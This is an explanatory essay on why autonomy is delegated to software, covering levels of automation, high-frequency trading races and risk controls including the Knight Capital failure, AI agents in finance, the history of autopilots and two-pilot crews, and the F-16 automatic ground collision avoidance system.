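# Why autonomy is built into software: trading algorithms, autopilots, planners and AI agents

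## What does it mean for software to be autonomous?

Autonomy, in engineering, is the range of decisions that a system makes and carries out without a person's approval. Software has had some autonomy for decades. Trading programs buy and sell shares, autopilots steer airliners, and planners aboard spacecraft choose the next activity while out of contact with the ground. More recently, developers have extended autonomy to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. In each case, people chose how much the software may do before a person has to approve. Their reasons, and how quickly they made the choice, differ from field to field.

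In engineering, software is autonomous if it pursues goals set by its designers and operators without a person taking part in real time. *Autonomy*, a 2020 University of Queensland primer on the legal debate about such systems, distinguishes this from the older sense in philosophy and law, in which an autonomous being governs itself by rules of its own making. No trading program does that, so only the engineering sense matters when a bank or an airline decides how much to delegate.

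### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the execution of a task by a machine, whether or not a person approves each step. Two autopilots show how it differs from autonomy. The first works the controls to keep the aircraft on a heading set by the pilot, even through gusts of wind. The second takes a destination, plots a course and steers around obstacles on the way. Both automate the steering completely. The first decides only small corrections, but the second is much more autonomous because it also chooses the route, which used to be the pilot's decision.

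Many engineers instead distinguish autonomous from automated systems by what happens inside the machine. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, calls systems "automated" if they follow clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data, and "autonomous" if they generate alternatives and decide under uncertainty. Fong's (2018) NASA overview, *Autonomous Systems*, likewise classes a satellite that runs through pre-planned commands as automated but not autonomous. The distinction matters in practice because, according to IEEE's *Autonomy*, engineers can test a fixed procedure exhaustively but need other methods to check a system capable of novel responses.

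The complexity of a program's decision-making is a poor guide to who is in charge. A trading program with ten fixed rules can spend millions before anyone looks at it, while an elaborate model that weighs hundreds of alternatives may do nothing until somebody clicks "approve". To explain why people stop requiring that approval, we have to look at what a program is allowed to do alone, not how it works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes this view, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as a deliberate decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and nobody supervises it. A drawback of this definition is that it counts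 a thermostat as autonomous, if only over one decision.

That oddity is less troubling if we describe autonomy as belonging to a task and to a relation with a particular person, rather than to a whole system. An airliner may land itself, but people still refuel it, and "autonomous aircraft" is shorthand for an aircraft that needs no pilot for certain functions someone has identified as critical. The level of autonomy can also change during a trip. In the University of Queensland's example, an aircraft plans its own route for part of the trip and leaves the riskier stretch to a human. The primer offers two ways to judge the degree of autonomy: how often a person has to step in, and how general the person's instructions are. "Fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" leaves far more to the system than a list of coordinates, altitudes and speeds.

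Surroundings matter as well. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, argues that a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals under a set of uncertainties, and proposes a formula for the level of autonomy, L:

L = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

A driverless airport train and a driverless car have much the same goal, to carry passengers safely. The train runs on fixed rails that nobody crosses, so little is uncertain except how fast people get on and off. The car has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers' lane changes, so the formula's second factor, uncertainty, is far larger. There is no agreed unit for either factor, so the formula works better as a reminder than as a measurement. It does explain why automating the same job can be routine in one place and very hard in another.

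### Levels, functions and loops

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that work to give to a computer. The scale has ten steps. In the version engineers usually cite, the computer offers no help at step 1. It presents all the options at step 2, a short list at step 3 and a single suggestion at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At step 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At step 8 it reports only if asked, and at step 9 only if its own program calls for a report. At step 10 the person is not involved at all.

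The important change comes between steps 5 and 6. At step 5 a human is "in the loop", meaning the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. At step 6 a human is "on the loop", meaning the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes. If that person has fallen asleep, the step 6 system goes ahead, whereas the step 5 system keeps waiting. Both arrangements are meant to provide oversight, a person's ability to understand, correct or stop what a system does. Neither guarantees it, because people can approve actions without reading them, and the screen they are watching can change too fast to follow.

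A single number for a system's level of automation can't show how that level varies between functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

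An invented trading order shows what this looks like. A fund is considering whether to buy 200,000 shares in a company.

- **Gathering information.** Software collects prices and trading volumes from several exchanges. No person reads the raw figures, so this function is fully automatic.
- **Analysing it.** A program estimates how far so large a purchase would push up the price, and an analyst adds a judgement about the company's prospects. The machine does about half of the work.
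- **Deciding.** The software displays one suggestion, and the portfolio manager is free to ignore it. That is step 4 on the older scale.
- **Acting.** Once the manager has confirmed the purchase, a program splits it into several hundred small trades and times them over the afternoon, with no further approval. That is step 7 or higher.

Whether this counts as "autonomous trading" depends on which function is meant. If the fund now lets the software buy whenever its estimate passes some threshold, only the decision function has changed, but the manager is no longer involved. The example also shows a weakness in the scheme, which is that the line between deciding and acting depends on how finely the task is divided. Splitting an order into small trades counts as acting, but it involves hundreds of small decisions about when to trade and how much.

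Most funds would cap the price the order-splitting program may pay, or its share of the day's trading, and have it stop at a set hour. These are operating limits, bounds set in advance within which a system may act without approval. By setting them, a person approves a whole class of actions at once. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) defines autonomy as independent decisions made under "bounded and delegated authority from human operators". Limits can also be combined with case-by-case approval, so that a system acts freely within them but needs a person's approval to go beyond them. People can loosen the limits over time. The IEEE explainer describes how the driverless-car company Waymo has approached full autonomy by gradually widening the conditions in which its cars may drive.

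The undersea scale is old but still used. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for people and AI systems that write software together, based on who may execute a task, break it into parts, start it, or change the terms of the collaboration. It maps these levels onto Sheridan and Verplank's steps. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. An operator directs everything; a collaborator shares the planning and the work; a consultant gives advice when the agent requests it; an approver gives consent only in specified situations, such as risky ones; and an observer can only monitor.

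### What autonomy leaves out

A welding robot may run for weeks without anyone touching it. By the measure used so far it is highly autonomous, and yet it seems a different sort of thing from a program that receives a one-line request and works out the rest. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call what the robot lacks agency. They decline to say where agency begins and instead give four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

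- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

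Their illustration is a review of the research on some subject. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching and selecting itself, so the user no longer specifies which papers matter. Autonomy, as Chan and colleagues see it, corresponds most closely to directness of impact and overlaps with the other three. Tool AI, which gives answers or proposals and leaves every action to a person, scores low on directness however clever it is. (Feng and colleagues use "agency" differently, for a capacity to act that grows with the tools an agent has. On their account a program that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised.)

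The four characteristics help with AI agents because the term still has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents*. They also report that two leading developers stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is mostly about directness. Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and use of tools, which is closer to underspecification. A product sold as an "agent" may therefore fit either definition.

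### Who grants autonomy, and for what reasons

An adoption driver is a reason that leads a developer, firm or user to grant a system more autonomy. The developer builds the capability and the points at which the system pauses for consent. The firm that deploys the system decides which tasks to give it and within what limits, and the user may be able to turn off approval requests. A regulator permits or forbids the arrangement, sometimes on quite different grounds in different fields. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts American defence, where the fear is that people will lose control over life-and-death decisions, with American transport, where many see removing the human driver as the benefit. These parties can have different motives, as when a developer wants sales and a user wants fewer interruptions.

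The University of Liverpool's *What is Autonomy?* lists three reasons engineers have long given for autonomy: direct human control may be infeasible because the place is too distant or dangerous, impossible because people cannot react quickly enough, or too expensive.

**Distance** is a reason for autonomy in space probes, deep-sea exploration and the clean-up of contaminated sites. Fong says autonomy is needed when decisions have to be made faster than the communication link allows, given its delays, bandwidth and hours of availability.

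**Speed** is a reason to make software autonomous even when a person sits next to the machine. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) includes automated stock trading and collision avoidance for uncrewed aircraft among its examples. Distance and speed are both problems of latency, the delay between an event and the response to it. The person's response arrives too late, either because the signal has far to travel or because human reactions are slow.

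Software may also be given autonomy because of **cost**. A person could approve each step in time, but the approval seems to cost more than it is worth. Keeping the person is still a real option, unlike in cases of latency, where the only alternative to autonomy is leaving the task undone. Removing the person to save money is a bet that the savings will exceed the damage from whatever goes unchecked.

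Two other possible reasons for autonomy are more contentious. One is human error. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists greater accuracy among the purposes of automation, and Fong lists cases in which manual control varies unacceptably because people differ in training and proficiency. Software makes mistakes too, often of kinds that people do not make, so human error favours autonomy only on tasks where the software's mistakes are fewer or less serious.

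The other candidate is **competition**. Chan and colleagues expect firms that deploy more agentic systems to earn more than their competitors, and they expect militaries to fear falling behind any adversary that no longer waits for human decisions. They argue this from incentives and do not measure it. Competition is the only one of the five reasons that has nothing to do with the task. A firm could find its people near enough, fast enough, affordable and accurate, and still remove the approval step because another firm had done so. Competition is hard to isolate as a reason, because the rival probably removed its own approval step for speed or cost. The clearest evidence would come from firms that would have preferred to keep a person in the loop but gave that up anyway.

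## Why do trading firms let software trade without asking a person?

Speed, cost and competition have led trading firms to hand decisions to software, and the importance of each varies with the kind of trade. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Algorithms accounted for 17% of cash-market turnover on India's National Stock Exchange in the 2011 financial year and 50% in 2025, according to figures in Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*.

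### What the software decides

Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets any feature of an order other than where to send it, such as whether to place it, when, at what price, for how many shares, or what to do with it afterwards. ESMA says this applies even if a trader must approve every order before it goes out, because the program has already chosen those features. How much the program does without a person depends on its job.

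Suppose a pension fund decides to buy 30,000 IBM shares and uses an order-splitting program to buy them over a day. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how such programs monitor several markets and choose the timing, price and size of each smaller order, sometimes partly at random.

Market makers have more to delegate. These firms offer both to buy and to sell a share, at slightly different prices, and hope to earn the difference, called the spread. A market maker's program sets both prices, changes them as news arrives and withdraws them when they look wrong. People choose which shares to quote and how much money to risk, but nobody has asked for any particular trade.

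Other programs look for quotes that a market maker hasn't yet updated. If the market maker is still offering a share at a price that the latest news has made too low, the program buys it before the offer disappears. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping, and the software even decides whether to trade. Some firms both quote their own prices and snipe other firms' quotes.

### One race, step by step

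Here is an invented example. A market maker in London is offering 400 shares in a company at £10.00 each.

1. The price of a share-index future jumps in Chicago. Every firm with a fast data link can work out that the London shares are now worth about half a penny more.
2. The market maker's program sends the exchange a message cancelling its offer, so that it can post a higher one.
3. At almost the same moment, programs at rival firms send orders to buy the 400 shares at the old price. Most are "immediate or cancel" orders, which the exchange either fills at once or discards.
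4. The exchange's outer computers check the messages and put them in a single queue. Its matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, then takes them one at a time.
5. If a rival's order is at the front, that rival gets the shares and gains about £2 (400 × £0.005). The market maker receives a reply that it was too late to cancel, and the other rivals get nothing. If the cancellation is at the front, all the rivals miss out.

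Somebody wins even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has identical equipment, because the exchange has to put one message first. That gives each firm a reason to pay for being very slightly faster. (Some economists would have exchanges collect orders and match them in frequent batch auctions instead, so that tiny differences in arrival time stop mattering.)

Ordinary market data show only the winner of such a race, because a failed order or a late cancellation does not change the published list of quotes. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) instead uses the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include the failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used its legal powers to obtain all of these messages for the 350 large companies in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in the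 late summer and autumn of 2015. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages, with times accurate to a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for quotes at the same price in the same stock, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the later sender could not have been reacting to the earlier message. The researchers set the maximum gap by adding the exchange's processing time, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they could find from any trading firm's machine, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

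The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of both wins and losses, so even the fastest lost often. Orders to trade won about 90% of races, and cancellations won about 10%. In at least half of the races, no cancellation arrived within 500 microseconds of the start.

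The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later, but there were about 71,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at around £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is an extrapolation from one exchange in 2015, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under other reasonable definitions of a race. The most important finding for autonomy is how short the races are, which was measured directly from the timestamps.

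A person needs roughly a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds, to press a button after a signal they are expecting. Compared with a winning margin of 10 microseconds, that is

200,000 ÷ 10 = 20,000 times too slow.

The average race lasted 79 microseconds, and a typical FTSE 100 stock had 537 races a day. Those races, run back to back, would take about 0.04 seconds and be over before the person's finger moved, even if the person spent no time thinking about whether the trade was a good idea.

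A firm that required a person to approve each order would therefore lose every race it entered, and as a market maker it would keep selling at outdated prices. The deadline is so short because other firms' machines are so fast, not because any investor needs to own a share ten microseconds sooner for its own sake. Speed and competition are thus largely the same reason for automation in this part of the market.

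### Trades that a person could make in time

A program buys the pension fund's 30,000 shares because it costs less than a person. It has all day to buy them, and a person used to do the job. Hendershott and colleagues recall that the fund might have hired a floor broker, who stood at the IBM post on the New York Stock Exchange and bought "a little bit here and there" to avoid driving up the price. As trading became electronic, a program could imitate the broker more cheaply.

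A trader could approve each piece, but if the program split the order into 400 pieces and the trader spent ten seconds on each, a single order would take more than an hour of the trader's time. The trader would be checking hundreds of small choices about timing, few of which matter much individually. A person still makes the important decision to buy 30,000 IBM shares.

Automation also multiplied the number of decisions. A Nasdaq executive quoted by Hendershott and colleagues said customers used to send about one order for each completed trade. By 2007 they sent as many as 50, because their programs cancelled so many orders. On the New York exchange, electronic messages about the average large company's shares rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to about 250 by the end of 2005. Requiring a person to approve each message would by then have forced firms to give up the strategy.

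It is harder to establish whether this saved investors money, because many other things changed in the same years. In a 2011 *Journal of Finance* paper, Hendershott and colleagues used a change in the New York Stock Exchange's rules to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading. Until 2003, the exchange's specialists, who were responsible for keeping an orderly market in each stock, had to publish the best available prices by hand. The exchange then automated this step for a few stocks at a time, which gave algorithms quicker feedback and increased their activity in some stocks before others.

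Spreads narrowed for large companies after the switch, so trading their shares became cheaper. This was mainly because those posting quotes lost less to better-informed traders. The study found no significant effect for smaller companies, though the test was weaker there. The firms posting quotes also earned more per trade than before, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They suggest that the early algorithms faced little competition because good ones took time and money to build.

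This was an early stage of automation, and the benefits may not have kept growing with speed. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading brought clear savings overall, but they estimate that races now cost investors about half a basis point, or £5 on every £100,000 traded. They calculate that eliminating the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity (roughly, what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%. For anyone outside the races, the case for letting software buy the pension fund's shares is therefore much stronger than the case for making trades another microsecond faster.

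### Limits checked by machine

Someone still has to stop a program that goes wrong. By 2010 some American brokers were letting customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name with no checks at all, an arrangement traders called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, includes a worked example of the danger. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

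1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million.

The rule, usually called the market access rule or 15c3-5, requires brokers to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches an exchange. The checks must reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject apparent mistakes, such as an order at an absurd price or one that seems to duplicate others. These include human slips, such as the SEC's example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000.

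People could not realistically approve each order. If each review took five seconds, a program sending 1,000 orders a second would need 5,000 reviewers, and every order would still go out five seconds late. Under the rule, people set the limits before trading, receive immediate reports of completed trades, and review the whole system at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the system complies.

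One commenter wanted brokers to count only completed trades against such a limit. The SEC insisted on counting orders as they are entered, because a fast program can commit a firm to huge purchases before anyone has added up the first few. But it let firms discount orders that were unlikely to go through. Simple limits can also restrict customers more than necessary. A broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges, and checks each exchange separately, has to cap each at $200,000, even if the customer is using only one of them.

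### Knight Capital

The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router, the program that split customers' orders into pieces and sent them to market, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested Power Peg afterward.

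When the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders with the switch on reached the eighth server. Power Peg started sending out pieces of them and could not detect when to stop. From 212 customer orders, Knight's router produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others, which it had sold without owning. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

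People had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. But their monitoring tool could not block orders. It showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

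Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight had people supervising the software, but they could not tell quickly what was wrong and had no ready way to stop it. Most of the missing safeguards would have been easy to add. A second technician could have checked the installation, and a simple program could have compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. Knight had an automatic shutdown that responded to losses for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but the router had nothing similar.

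An SEC rule already required such controls, but Knight did not have them. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's systems and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

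### How firms supervise their algorithms now

ESMA now expects firms to limit both a customer's whole order and the running total of its pieces, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot exceed the original amount. This check would have caught Power Peg. ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which hold an unusual order until the trader confirms it. A person therefore has to approve only the few orders that trigger a soft block.

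Many firms back up these limits with a kill switch, which stops a program's trading at once. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. It also wants firms that rent algorithms from a supplier to be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

Much of the human judgement comes before a program goes live. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. At many, several departments had to approve an algorithm before release. Firms tested algorithms in simulated markets, and some firms used data from past periods of stress. Firms then released the algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many firms also stopped any order that broke a limit from leaving their own gateway.

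The weakness was that compliance staff in some firms knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms did not understand well how the suppliers had developed them. Limits can also be badly chosen, and software will enforce a useless limit as reliably as a good one. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a report by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes brokers whose limits were unreasonable for their kind of business and others that exempted whole types of order from their price checks.

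### Language models arrive where there is time to think

Large investment firms use AI agents mainly for research, where microseconds don't matter. Republic World describes a system at the hedge-fund manager Man Group in which one agent proposes trading ideas, another writes code to test them and a third evaluates the results. Balyasny, another hedge-fund manager, says an agent cut one economic analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. People still decide which strategies get money and how much. The Republic World article is promotional and the firms reported these results themselves, but the division of labour makes sense. A person has time to read a research report before risking millions on it, and a mistake could cost far more than the review.

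Professional traders don't expect software agents to replace them soon. Those in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, point to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though they have a personal stake in the question. The best available figures cover financial services as a whole and predate most of today's agents. In November 2024 the Bank of England reported that only 2% of AI uses in the sector were fully autonomous, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *About AI In Financial Services* (2026). Around 24% were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions.

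Private investors have moved faster. The American trading platform Robinhood says that more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for trading by AI agents since May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans*. Robinhood also plans a feature that runs a customer's standing strategies in the background. The agent saves customers the trouble of placing trades themselves. Latency can't be the main reason to use one, since someone adjusting their savings could usually wait until the evening. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how often customers still approve the trades.

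Pre-trade limits also cannot ensure that such agents use good judgment. Mondaq contrasts two instructions from an executive who owns shares in their employer. One is to keep those shares below 25% of the portfolio, which any conventional program could follow and any other program could check. The other is to manage the holding "prudently", taking account of tax, the need for cash and everything else the executive owns. An automatic limit can block a sale that is too large, but someone has to review the agent's reasons to judge whether a permitted sale was prudent, which takes some of the time the customer hoped to save.

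## Why do aircraft fly themselves while two pilots stay on board?

An autopilot flies a modern airliner for most of a long journey, and on many types it can also land the aircraft. European rules still generally require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airlines have automated much of the flying but kept a crew who can take over, whereas trading firms stopped asking people to approve individual trades.

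### What airlines automated, and why

The first autopilots relieved pilots of the constant small corrections that early aeroplanes needed to stay level, which were exhausting over several hours. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a stabiliser near Paris by flying past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked along the wing. The stabiliser used gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep their orientation when the aircraft tilts. It measured the tilt as the angle between the wheels and the aircraft, then moved the controls to correct it. In 1933 Wiley Post flew around the world alone in under eight days, with an autopilot to hold the aircraft steady while he navigated and rested. Pilots could do everything these autopilots did, but less steadily and not for days on end.

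Fog was a different problem because pilots couldn't see enough of the runway to land by eye. In 150 metres of visibility, a pilot landing at 70 metres a second sees each piece of runway about two seconds before reaching it. An automatic landing system follows radio beams from the runway and uses a radio altimeter to judge when to raise the nose before touchdown. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight in 1965. The Trident had three parallel control channels, so that two could override a faulty third. The crew still chose whether to attempt the landing and could abandon it.

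Fuel prices rose steeply in the 1970s, and airlines began to adopt flight management computers, which work out the most economical route, speeds and point of descent. The airline tells the computer how to trade fuel against time with a single number, the cost index:

cost index = cost of a minute of flight ÷ cost of a kilogram of fuel

If a minute costs $30 and a kilogram of fuel costs $0.75, the index is 40, and flying faster is worthwhile if it burns less than 40 kg of extra fuel per minute saved. The calculation is tedious by hand and changes with the wind, so the computer saves the crew work and the airline fuel.

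All of this made the pilots' job easier and reduced the rest of the crew, but it didn't remove a pilot. In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit might hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article in the Bosnian edition of Forbes. By the late 1970s many cockpits had three crew members, and the airlines wanted to cut that to two.

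### Removing the flight engineer

The flight engineer watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems, usually from a panel at the side of the cockpit. As manufacturers automated that work, airlines saw that they could save the engineer's salary. The unions resisted. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United Airlines had to fly the Boeing 737, which was meant for a crew of two, with three from 1968 until 1981.

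The argument reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved for two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected strongly. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981 under an agreement that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Four months later, the task force's unanimous *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two pilots could fly the aircraft safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member.

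ALPA argued that a third person gave an extra margin when the workload rose unexpectedly, and a third pair of eyes to spot other aircraft, though it did not generally claim that two-pilot jets were unsafe. It also said that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted and sometimes added work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that the third person could see little from the engineer's seat and, with less to do, might get bored or distract the others.

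Both sides had accident statistics to support them. A Boeing study found that two-pilot jets had the better record. A critic at Western Airlines reclassified the accidents using the official investigators' causes and found the opposite, because the result depended on which crashes were blamed on the crew. The task force compiled its own data without removing any accidents and judged the two records "essentially indistinguishable". Two-pilot jets had flown in the United States since the mid-1960s and made 42% of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, so the task force had plenty of data to compare.

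The measurement of workload was weaker. Douglas, the manufacturer, had counted the observable tasks each pilot performed, and conceded that this method missed mental effort such as monitoring the automation. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots used to a crew of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two saw no difference. The group accepted that each side had economic interests and thought both were sincere about safety. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now presents the change as one the union accepted only after rigorous testing.

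### A system that takes control from the pilot

In fighter aircraft, automation can even overrule the pilot. Most F-16 pilots who die in crashes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may have lost track of which way is up, concentrated too hard on a target, or passed out because a tight turn drained the blood from their brains. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012).

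Engineers first tried warning the pilot. A programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems with no change in its accident rate per flying hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to an alarm, and a disoriented one may respond by pulling the stick the wrong way. The alarms also went off too early, so pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off.

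The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the recovery itself. It works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the software locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead, and draws a profile of the highest points.
3. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
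4. As that path nears the terrain, two arrowheads move towards each other on the pilot's display, and a warning sounds.
5. When the predicted path touches the profile, the software takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the software returns control to the pilot.

The third step is the main improvement over an alarm set at a fixed height. A simplified calculation shows why. In a 5-g pull, about 1 g goes into holding up the aircraft's weight, which leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards. If the aircraft dives at speed v and angle θ, and is already upright, then

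height lost ≈ v² ÷ (4g) × (1 − cos θ)

At 250 metres a second, an aircraft in a 10-degree dive loses about 24 metres before it levels out, while one in a 45-degree dive loses about 470 metres. An alarm set at 500 metres would protect the pilot in the steeper dive but sound throughout ordinary low-level flight, and one set at 100 metres would come too late for the steeper dive.

### Why waiting made the system acceptable

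Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it can save them only if they are willing to leave it on. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last, even though it was the purpose of the project. If the system had spoiled attack runs by pulling up too soon, pilots would have switched it off, and it would have failed as the six alarms did.

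To find out what "too soon" meant, the engineers asked test pilots to dive at the ground from many angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Their limits were fairly consistent when measured in time instead of height, and they did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from the ground. The engineers set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too late for most people but enough for a computer.

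The delay also tests whether the pilot is able to respond. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will almost always have pulled up before the software acts, so one who hasn't probably can't. The software therefore rarely takes over from a pilot who could have made the decision. In trading, the deadline was short because rival machines were fast, whereas here the designers chose to wait until little time was left so that the pilot would keep control for as long as possible.

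Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability, the arrowheads that let them anticipate it, and its recovery manoeuvre, which was the same one they had learned in training. Fifteen test pilots are a small and unusual group, but the finding fits what happened to the earlier alarms. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more recklessly.

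A pilot can end the automatic recovery at any moment, or pull harder than the software does. The pilot is therefore on the loop, as defined earlier, although with less than a second to go, it is more realistic to veto the recovery by pulling up before the system acts.

### The record, and the years it took

Shapiro describes a 2016 case in which a student F-16 pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times as the jet fell from more than three miles up to under 4,400 feet. The student had less than four seconds to live when the jet rolled upright and climbed. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had saved the jet until they watched the recording.

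Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the true figure may now be higher. Counting a save also means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, though that is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground. Even the lower count exceeds the 10 lives the Air Force forecast the system would save over the F-16's remaining service.

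According to Shapiro, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of a study of past accidents. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had counted accidents without dividing them by hours flown. When he accounted for the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He also calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR says that cost savings finally got the technology adopted.

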